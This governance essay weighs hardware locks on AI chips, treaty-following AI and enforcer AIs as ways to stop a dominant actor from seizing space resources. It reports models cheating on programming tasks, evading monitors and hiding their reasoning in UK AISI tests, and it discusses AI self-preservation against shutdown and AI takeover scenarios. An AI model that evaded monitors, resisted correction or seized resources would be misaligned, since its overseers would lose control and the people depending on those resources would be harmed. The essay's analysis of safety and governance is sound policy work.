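*Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, observes that authority over the chips belongs to whoever holds the key that signs their licences. If only the American government held the key, it could shut down chips smuggled into Shanghai, but nobody else could shut down the chips in Virginia.

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear warheads stationed with NATO forces. Allied crews could keep the warheads on their bases but could not fire them without a code that the Americans held. The locks had no effect on American policy or on the warheads that Britain and France built for themselves.

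A lock can bind the strongest party only if it requires someone else's consent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that accept new rules only if several governments have signed them. Each set of rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would stop working unless the signers renewed it.

The number of signatures a renewal needs determines who can restrain whom. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union each hold a key. If renewal takes all three signatures, China alone can stop every American chip within three months. If it takes two, China needs Europe's help. If it takes one, the United States can renew the old rules for itself indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie see a danger in requiring every signature, since any signer could threaten to shut down the whole world's computing.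 But requiring fewer would do much less to restrain a leader with a loyal ally.

The signers would also have to trust that the locks were genuine. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor, with the chip working only when both gave the same output. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in a thousand, and a cheat had slipped in a thousand doctored devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the cheat needed only ten doctored devices, that chance would fall to about 1%.

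### Limiting computing is not the same as limiting conduct

A chip can measure how many operations it has performed but not what people do with the results. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which is the same calculation whether the person running it means to repair the weaknesses or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie add that a chip could hardly detect that it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was delivering packages or bombs.

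The same problem is worse for asteroid mining. Mining ore for sale takes the same navigation, drilling and refining as mining ore to take over the asteroid. The two differ in how much the owner takes, whether it lets anyone else land, and what it claims in law. Even lawyers with all the facts disagree about when use becomes appropriation, so no engineer could write the test into a chip. The owner also supplies the chip's inputs, and could feed it false camera images or describe the mining as a training exercise.

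Locks are better suited to rules about quantities. A chip can already estimate its distance from a trusted computer by timing a reply, because no signal travels faster than light. Petrie and colleagues want to use this to confirm which country a chip is in, but it could also support a crude space rule. A chip that stopped unless it got a reply from Earth within half a second could not work more than 75,000 kilometres away, well short of the Moon. A twelve-hour limit would let it work somewhat beyond Neptune but not on the way to another star.

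This rule would cover only locked chips, and a probe might not need many chips. Petrie designed the embedded locks to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, because training a powerful model takes huge numbers of them. Each of the two Voyager probes left the Solar System with about 70 kilobytes of computer memory. A self-replicating probe would need far more, but perhaps a few unlocked processors made before the agreement would be enough. Chip locks might therefore restrain the AI research that makes such probes possible but do little to stop a launch once that research was finished.

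### Locks on rockets, factories and copies

Governments could instead try to lock the equipment that acts in space. Apart from AI chips, all of these locks exist only as ideas.

| Equipment | What the lock would check | Status in late 2026 | How an owner might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Licence, amount of computing, rough location | Detailed designs; some location tools in use | Make unlocked chips |
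| Launch vehicle | Several governments' consent to each flight | Idea only | Build another rocket |
| Probe factory | Energy use, and the design of each product | Idea only; no such factory exists | Have the factory make an unlocked one |
| Self-replicating machine | Number of copies still allowed | Idea only; no such machine exists in space | Make one copy without the counter |

The launch lock would need the least new technology. Rockets at American launch sites already carry systems that destroy them or cut their engines if they stray off course. Those systems protect people on the ground, and the launching country controls them. A lock against forbidden missions would instead keep the engines from starting until foreign governments had signed. Like inspection before launch, it could not control what mining machines built later.

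A replication lock could set a limit on copying before the first machine left. Each machine would carry a counter of the copies it could still make. After each copy, the old machine's counter would drop by one, and the new machine would start at that same lower number. A machine that started at 10 could therefore lead to at most 1,024 machines, including itself. This would allow a useful mine but prevent an exponential takeover. To make more copies, the owner would need a new licence, and a request from the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than eight years to be answered. Petrie also describes locks that number their requests in order, so the signers could work out the next request and send the licence before receiving it, which would halve the wait.

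But a machine that can copy every part of itself can also make its own chips, including the one with the counter. Its owner could send it a design without the lock. To prevent this, the parties could make the machine unable to produce one necessary part, perhaps the guarantee processor itself, and supply that part only from Earth. The machine would then no longer be fully self-replicating, and the lock would last only until the owner enabled it to make the missing part.

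### The replacement-time test

Locked equipment restrains its owner only while the owner needs it. The owner could escape by building a replacement, breaking the lock or stealing the keys, and will presumably choose whatever is fastest. That escape time is the lock's breakout time, so the lock binds only if

fastest escape time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

with both sides counted from the moment the owner starts trying to escape.

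Suppose a leader's AI chips need a joint licence every three months, and it secretly starts building a factory for unlocked chips. The factory will take 42 months to start production, about as long as the Taiwanese company TSMC needed between breaking ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and starting volume production. The other signers notice after six months, spend three months agreeing that it is a breach, and refuse to renew the licences. The last ones run out within another three months. A year after it began, the leader has no licensed chips, and its factory is still two and a half years from completion. It would probably give in at that point, or not start the factory at all.

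The picture changes if the leader's AI and robots can build faster while the other governments take as long as before.

| Speed of construction | Time to replace the chips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 42 months | Signers act 30 months before completion |
| 2 times faster | 21 months | 9 months before completion |
| 3.5 times faster | 12 months | Just as the factory opens |
| 10 times faster | About 4 months | About 8 months too late |

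At ten times today's speed, the factory would be running before anyone noticed it. The other signers could gain time with monthly licences and resident inspectors. If they took a month to notice the factory and two weeks to decide, and the licences took another month to expire, the lock would hold until the leader could build nearly 17 times as fast as today. But shorter licences would make accidents more serious, since a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel could shut down hospitals' computers as well as weapons laboratories.

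Locks further up the supply chain would help more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the machines in factories that make guarantee processors could require authorisation before producing any other design. If every advanced chip factory had such locks, the leader would have to replace the chipmaking machines too. ASML took about two decades to bring its most advanced machines into mass production. If replacing everything took fifteen years at today's speed, even a leader that worked ten times as fast would need 18 months, longer than the year the signers needed in the example. Aarne and Petrie note that governments could deliberately keep the chip supply chain divided among countries.

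Aarne and Petrie also raise an objection to relying on locks. If two rivals only inspect each other and one breaks the agreement, the other can start racing the same day. But if both have locked their chips and one has secretly learned to unlock them, the honest side must first find a way to unlock its own. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that inspection alone may often be more stable, except where even a short breach could be decisive, because a response would then come too late anyway. They think such a breach might have to succeed within hours, which did not seem plausible to them in 2025. It becomes more plausible the faster AI research goes.

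### Could AI break the locks?

Forging a licence could be quick and hard to detect, whereas building replacement hardware is slow and visible. The locks depend on digital signatures, which are secure only as long as nobody finds a quick way to solve the mathematical problem behind them.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. The attack halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it reduced the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the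 scheme (Wetmore 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

The result did not endanger anyone's computers, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Its larger keys also remain impractical to break, and the attack does not affect the other candidates. Wetmore takes the result as a sign that public review works. But a designer might have chosen a scheme like HAWK for a lock that had to last, and two years of human scrutiny had not exposed its weakness. In Petrie's main design, the public keys are part of the circuit, which prevents tampering but also means that nobody could repair a broken scheme without replacing the chips.

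Petrie anticipates this and recommends putting several kinds of lock on every chip, so that one mathematical discovery would not defeat them all. Some would use no cryptography. Such a lock could share 10,000 secret random bits with the signers and require a different 50 of them for each licence. After a hundred licences, an eavesdropper would know about half of the bits and would have to guess the other 25 or so for a new licence. At one guess a second, that would take about a year for a single lock. No advance in mathematics would speed this up, but someone with good enough instruments might read the bits directly from the chip.

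A dominant actor would probably have the best AI for finding such flaws, and strong reasons to keep them secret. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign any change to the rules, so that everyone else's chips stayed locked. The locks would then help that state become dominant, which they were meant to prevent.

AI can also strengthen the locks. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, work that used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks and show that 239 test programs built from the libraries cannot crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes.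 A separate program checked every proof. The proofs do not rule out other kinds of bug.

The software in a lock is a good candidate for this treatment, because it is small and a licence is far shorter than 64 megabytes. Engineers could then prove that it never accepts a licence without a valid signature, which would block many of the usual ways of breaking into computers. Such a proof would not have protected a lock that used HAWK, because software that carries out a signature scheme correctly is still insecure once someone breaks the scheme. It also would not stop an attacker with a laser, because it assumes that the chip works as designed. Aarne and Petrie consider physical protection much harder to prove correct than software.

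The attacker also has more time. A lock's designers have to finish before the chip goes to the factory, but the chip's owner can keep attacking the lock for as long as the chip is in use, with better AI every year.

### After the leader has won

A leader that became dominant with its locks still in place could try to force the other signers to cooperate. A government that cannot defend its territory may not be able to refuse a signature, and soldiers could seize its keys. A signer might threaten to destroy its key first. If renewal needed every signature, destroying one key would stop all the locked chips within three months, including the signer's own. Petrie treats the destruction of keys as a form of attack and recommends keeping backups in several places, which would make this threat less believable.

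The threat would matter only if the leader still depended on locked chips, which is unlikely once it is dominant. Aarne and Petrie calculate that a state gains by leaving an agreement only if its chance of winning is above 74%, assuming it values winning 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and sees a 10% risk that a renewed race would end in catastrophe. A leader that has already won is above that threshold, and it could leave if it had enough unlocked factories.

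Locks can therefore slow an actor's rise, and perhaps prevent it from ever becoming dominant, but they are unlikely to restrain it once it is. The delay could still decide the outcome if other governments used it to keep pace or to stop a breakout. For that, the locks would have to be in most chips before the race speeds up. Ansari cites an estimate that work begun now would achieve this between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

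## Could AI systems enforce the rules against their own makers?

A state can escape a hardware lock by having its AI design chips without one, but only if the AI will do the work. A dominant actor would probably rely on AI to run its factories, write its software and guard its territory, so it could replace its chips far more easily than it could do without its AI systems. Four designs are meant to turn that dependence into a restraint.

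| Design | What happens when the maker breaks a rule | What rivals would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | The AI won't do the forbidden work | That the maker has no capable AI without this restriction |
| AI that penalises its own side | The AI damages something the maker values | That the AI would really do it, and that the maker can't disarm it |
| Jointly built enforcer | A separate AI with its own forces stops the breach | That no party has a hidden way to control it |
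| Enforcer on every probe | An AI at the destination stops the breach | That no probe leaves without one |

### AI that refuses the order

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues made the case for law-following AI. They want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, especially when doing a government's work. A human official can refuse an illegal order, and may go to prison for obeying it. An AI agent that does whatever its user wants provides no such check.

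Law-following AI would do little by itself to enforce the space rules, because a dominant state writes its own laws. American law already lets companies own what they extract in space, so a law-following American system might carry out orders to mine the whole asteroid belt.

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed treaty-following AI in the same year. Such a system generally does what its government asks but refuses actions that would breach a specified treaty. If two rivals used only such systems in their ministries, armies and factories, each would have some assurance that the other's next leader couldn't simply order a breach.

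Much depends on the treaty's terms. The Outer Space Treaty lets a party withdraw on a year's notice, and a system that followed it faithfully would presumably accept a lawful withdrawal and start taking orders again. To bind a dominant state, the system would have to keep following the treaty until the other parties released that state. Lawyers also disagree about whether mining an asteroid counts as appropriating it under Article II, so the system would refuse or comply according to the reading its trainers preferred. A limit on probe launches would be easier to apply, because the system would only have to check whether a launch had the required consent.

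Even a clear rule is hard for an AI system to apply when it sees only part of a project. An engineer could ask one copy of the system for a drill, another for a small refinery and a third for an engine, and each request would look like ordinary asteroid mining. The copies would have to share records to detect that the parts made a self-replicating probe. The restriction would also have to cover every capable system the state had, because the state could run one unrestricted model on as many computers as it could spare. Rivals would therefore still need to inspect data centres.

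Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would go further than refusal. Astral Codex Ten explains that governments would hand AI systems the "sovereignty layer" around 2040, once researchers were very certain that the systems were aligned. Presidents would still run day-to-day policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. The same arrangement could cover launch sites and mining fleets. A government would have to hand over this control before it knew it had won, because afterwards it would gain nothing by doing so.

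### AI that punishes its own side

Fin Moorhouse's Forethought essay on early deals suggests that each party could build the terms of a deal into AI-controlled systems able to damage that party if it defected. He also describes systems that would retaliate against the other side, and compares these with Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. An AI could respond more precisely than Dead Hand, with a small penalty for a small breach.

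The penalty need not be certain to deter a breach. On Moorhouse's figures for an even split, a 7.5% risk of ruin would deter a winner that cared mostly about avoiding ruin. But a leader planning a breach would try to disarm the system first, so the system would have to treat tampering as a breach too. This makes false alarms dangerous. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of wrongly ruining its own country would have almost a 10% chance of doing so within a century. Milder penalties could reduce the danger, but they would not stop anyone from taking half of the Solar System.

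Moorhouse worries mainly about verification. A government could build a system that passed every inspection and then did nothing when that government broke the rules. Its rival would have to check the AI's intentions as well as the government's, and checking the AI's may be no easier.

### An enforcer that rivals build together

The United States and China could build a joint AI system instead of trusting each other's. Moorhouse imagines AI systems, bound to enforce the deal, controlling an impartial military strong enough to deter both countries. He notes that a world police force has never been feasible because anyone who captured a force that strong would win everything, but he hopes that jointly designed AI could be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

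*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* develops a similar idea in more detail. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", a government that does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. A night-watchman artificial superintelligence (ASI) would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. It would also prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that it hadn't audited, and would keep improving itself so that the limit on everyone else's AI could rise.

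The proposal addresses space directly, using the example of a hypothetical treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other powers all of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. Nobody today would accept that treaty, since the signatories didn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were trading. By the same reasoning, if Singapore bought a claim to a large part of the reachable universe and sent probes to settle it, the night watchman would stop the probes. The proposal does not specify how or when it would begin to allow such claims.

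The major powers would first agree on a written description of the AI's duties. They would then need enough access to its training to be sure that developers had used the agreed text and had not hidden a back door. The major powers could change the AI's duties or retire it only by consensus. The rules would not name the United States or China, which might no longer be important in a hundred years. If the two countries couldn't trust a single system, each might build its own, with the Chinese system watching the United States and its allies and the American system watching the rest of the world. *A night-watchman ASI* leaves open what would happen when the two systems disagreed.

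One reader objected that banning war changes every later negotiation, because countries bargain based on what will happen if they fail to agree. On Earth, the fallback could be present borders and property, but unclaimed space has no obvious equivalent. If nobody may launch without agreement, a small state can hold out for a large share, but if whoever arrives first keeps what it finds, the leader has no reason to negotiate. The powers would therefore have to settle much of the argument over space before they switched on the enforcer.

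Another reader doubted that better technology would help much, because governments could already make drastic commitments, such as promising a joint nuclear attack on any violator, and find fairly impartial human judges. They have rarely wanted to do either. The reader thought an enforcer that reliably used its surveillance for only one purpose might be a bigger advance.

A jointly built enforcer would itself hold a decisive strategic advantage. The rules would no longer have to bind a dominant state, but the enforcer's builders would have to get its aims right before it became too powerful to correct. The proposal assumes that researchers have basically solved this problem and that neither country is already so far ahead that it has no need to share.

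### A nightwatchman on every probe

An enforcer on Earth could stop launches from the Solar System but could not police settlements around other stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) explains why. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. They would then have to decide who should respond, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences. Historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia. A message to the nearest other star takes about seventeen times as long.

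The proposal expands on a remark in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040* (Plan A). Every probe leaving the Solar System would have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The nightwatchman would:

- keep a decisive strategic advantage within the colony, by monitoring large industry and any new superintelligence;
- stop probes from leaving the colony unless they carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed limits on wasteful racing;
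- audit how the colony used computers and other resources, to prevent prohibited activities;
- enforce contracts with distant settlements if the parties asked it to, and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects.

The prohibited activities would do irreversible harm. A settlement might burn up whole stars to accelerate its probes, or create suffering on an enormous scale. It might even destroy everything within reach, for instance by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. Forethought cites an estimate of about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

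Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen new rules, perhaps after a vote of all the settlements, or warn them of a newly discovered danger. Messages would take anywhere from years to millions of years to arrive, and the expansion of the universe would eventually stop them from reaching the most distant settlements. Forethought therefore suggests delaying settlement until people have thought carefully about the rules and know which dangers are physically possible.

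Slow probes, or probes that can't copy themselves, might not need a nightwatchman. But nobody knows exactly which capabilities make a probe dangerous, and sending the nightwatchman later would be risky because a colony might outrun or overpower it.

The nightwatchmen would have to be extremely reliable because there would be so many of them. The proposal refers to billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems. Even a billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would need 10¹⁵ nightwatchmen. To keep the expected number of failures below one, each would need less than a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of ever failing. Engineers could not establish that by testing alone, since 95% confidence would require about 3 × 10¹⁵ independent tests without a failure, which would take about 95,000 years at a thousand tests a second. They would have to rely on mathematical proof instead, and a proof needs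 an exact definition of the property being proved. Nobody has such a definition for astronomical suffering, as they do for memory safety in software.

The paper raises several objections to its own proposal. A bad set of rules could last indefinitely. Rules that were hard to change might block moral progress, but somebody might change them for the worse if they were easy to change. The paper responds that other ways to prevent disaster, such as having one AI make every important decision, would leave people even less freedom.

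A flaw shared by every nightwatchman would also threaten every settlement at once. Using different designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one fails. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. A single shared design would then have a 1% chance of endangering all the settlements. With a hundred independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed, and a single failure may be enough to destroy everything if vacuum decay is possible.

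Surveillance would have to be extensive, and might cover every large industrial site. The proposal would limit enforcement to the gravest harms and otherwise let colonies govern themselves. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but this would leave nobody to prevent mass suffering. The authors say they would probably oppose the idea if engineers could not guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

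None of this explains who would make a dominant actor put a nightwatchman on its first probe. The actor might want one anyway, because its colonies would drift away from its values over thousands of years, and some could become rivals to it or to one another. If it cared about distant galaxies, it would have good reason to restrain its descendants, but it would also write the rules.

Those rules might not include non-appropriation. The supplement's nightwatchman is supposed to protect property, including stars and galaxies, so governments would first have to replace or reinterpret Article II. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, one option in the supplement is to distribute 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on, and another is to make people wait before selling their claims. One concern in the supplement is that if people expect bargaining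 power to decide who gets what, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing its risks.

*Contra AI 2040* argues that claims people can sell would create that incentive, because the rich could turn their present wealth into galaxies. It recommends shares that nobody can sell, because it expects sellable ones to repeat Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when most people sold their vouchers cheaply and a few insiders gained control of industry. A nightwatchman would make such a mistake much harder to undo, since it would defend the resulting property for as long as it ran.

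### What do developers tell their models to refuse?

Anthropic comes closest to asking for an AI that would refuse its own maker. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to behave and guides their training. The constitution says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check by replacing them. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help anyone seize power that way, even if Anthropic asks.

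Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether the actor is open about its actions. Helping with the most extreme and flagrant seizures of power is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments.

A company's attempt to seize the asteroids could pass part of this test. If the company held a valid American licence and announced its plans, the process would be lawful and open. It would do badly on accountability if other countries could not contest the result later. Claude might reasonably help at first and refuse only when the company was close to escaping everyone's control, but it would be hard to recognise that point from a request to improve a solar collector.

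The absolute prohibitions restrict what Claude does but don't instruct it to stop other people, so it is not meant to be an enforcer. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is more explicit and forbids a model to adopt for itself the goal of acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Both companies have good reasons for this, since a model that attacked whatever it took for wrongdoing would sometimes be mistaken, and someone could trick it into attacking the innocent.

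Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution without the consent of any government or rival. Under the document, Claude should not resist correction, retraining or shutdown by Anthropic's legitimate decision-making processes. If those processes were engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but it still should not deceive anyone, sabotage work or try to escape. So a company determined to break a space rule could train a replacement for a model that refused to help, provided it had staff or another AI willing to do the work. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, and not some that it trains for specialised uses.

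This is a reasonable choice while nobody can be sure a model's values are right, since a model that resisted retraining would be dangerous if its values were wrong. But it means the published rules for today's models can't bind the company that writes them. A treaty-following AI would have to refuse correction unless several parties agreed, much as a jointly controlled chip accepts new rules only with several signatures.

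### Do trained rules hold?

A written rule binds a model only if training makes the model follow it. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its successes. The model might obey a rule because it has adopted the rule as its own, or only because the grader rewards obedience, and its behaviour during training can look the same in both cases.

If a jointly built enforcer learned to do what its grader rewarded instead of following the treaty, it would favour whoever controlled the grading. A country that secretly influenced the grader could get an enforcer that passed every test and still served that country. Both sides would therefore have to control the grading as carefully as the written rules.

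In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When researchers ask them to control what their written reasoning reveals, they have also become better at doing so. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions, recent models evaded the monitor more often than older ones. The institute found that no other method could yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

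The models in these tests were instructed to hide their reasoning or escape, so the results measure their ability to do so, not whether they would do so without instructions. That ability matters for verification even without any sign of intent. An inspector who wants to know whether a rival's AI is really following a treaty or only appearing to can read its reasoning, watch its behaviour or examine its internal workings. Reading its reasoning and watching its behaviour are becoming less reliable, and examining its internal workings is not ready to replace them.

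None of these tests gave a model real power over its maker, but the results are still strong reasons not to trust a system trained with today's methods to control missiles or police a star system. They do not show that better methods are impossible, and a future enforcer might use a quite different design. Plan A allows about ten years for very capable AI researchers to work on the problem before governments hand over any control.

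### If the AI system is itself dominant

If an AI system held a decisive strategic advantage, its makers could not correct it. If training had given it a lasting commitment to a space rule, the rule might bind it better than any treaty has bound a state, because it would not want to break the rule. Without that commitment, it would leave the asteroids to others only when that suited its other aims.

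People disagree sharply about whether human property would survive. Sceptics argue that property has always rested on force. The Aztecs owned gold, and the Spanish took it by force. An AI far more capable than any human could keep the universe for itself or get people to sign it away in a contract they didn't understand. If there were many such AIs, they might respect one another's property to avoid damaging fights, but they would have no reason to extend this to humans. Even a kind AI might not preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived.

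A common reply is that an aligned AI would probably follow a specification written by its company, as today's models do. The specification would tell it to obey the law and serve its users, and changing it would require the cooperation of staff, shareholders and eventually the government. If superintelligence arrived soon afterwards, there would be little time to replace the existing legal order, so money and property might survive. On this view, a space rule could survive for the same reason if it were already in the law or the specification.

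The sceptics answer that current models don't reliably follow their specifications, since they sometimes cheat on programming tasks. They add that a chief executive could fill key posts with loyal people and then change the specification, or that a whole company could serve itself at everyone else's expense. Defenders point out that safety staff at OpenAI have repeatedly quit, criticised its leadership and founded competitors, which suggests that employees would not simply go along. This reply is fairly persuasive about a secret plot by one executive, but much weaker against the worry that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence follow any specification.

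Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving even a misaligned AI a reason to stay at peace with humans. They model the two sides as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Humans want to switch the AI off because it uses resources for aims they don't share, the AI wants to prevent this, and each side does best by striking first. The AI would have no reason to believe a promise not to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans might, for example, supply computing power in return for a cancer cure, and many such small trades could be worth more to both sides than a war.

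In their simplest example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both would do better with any peaceful split that gave each more than that. This would do little to protect humans against a dominant AI. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of the resources, it could expect about 98% from fighting. Peace would still be possible, but humans would have to accept 2% or less.

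Trade could continue even with an AI that did every job better than people. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants only to find prime numbers and has too few chips. It might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could spend all its computing power on primes. But if energy were its scarcest resource, it would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve, because humans need energy too.

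Factories in space would weaken both reasons for peace. Sunlight there could relieve an energy shortage, but robots already adapted to the asteroids would have little use for human workers, and people on Earth would struggle to damage anything the AI valued. Salib and Goldstein accept that their incentives fail for an arbitrarily powerful AI, which could attack while losing almost nothing and would not need to trade. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI that people consider for rights is already that powerful.

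Salib and Goldstein's proposal is meant for AI systems of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but would still lose something in a war. Such a system could use its new property to become dominant, so they would attach duties to its rights, such as reporting how it used computing power and not improving itself without human oversight. They would also deny it any right to copy itself freely. A launch limit and a cap on self-expanding industry in space would fit among these duties, since a system that owned one self-replicating mine could soon own thousands. While the system still depended on trade with Earth, a court could fine it or refuse to enforce its contracts.
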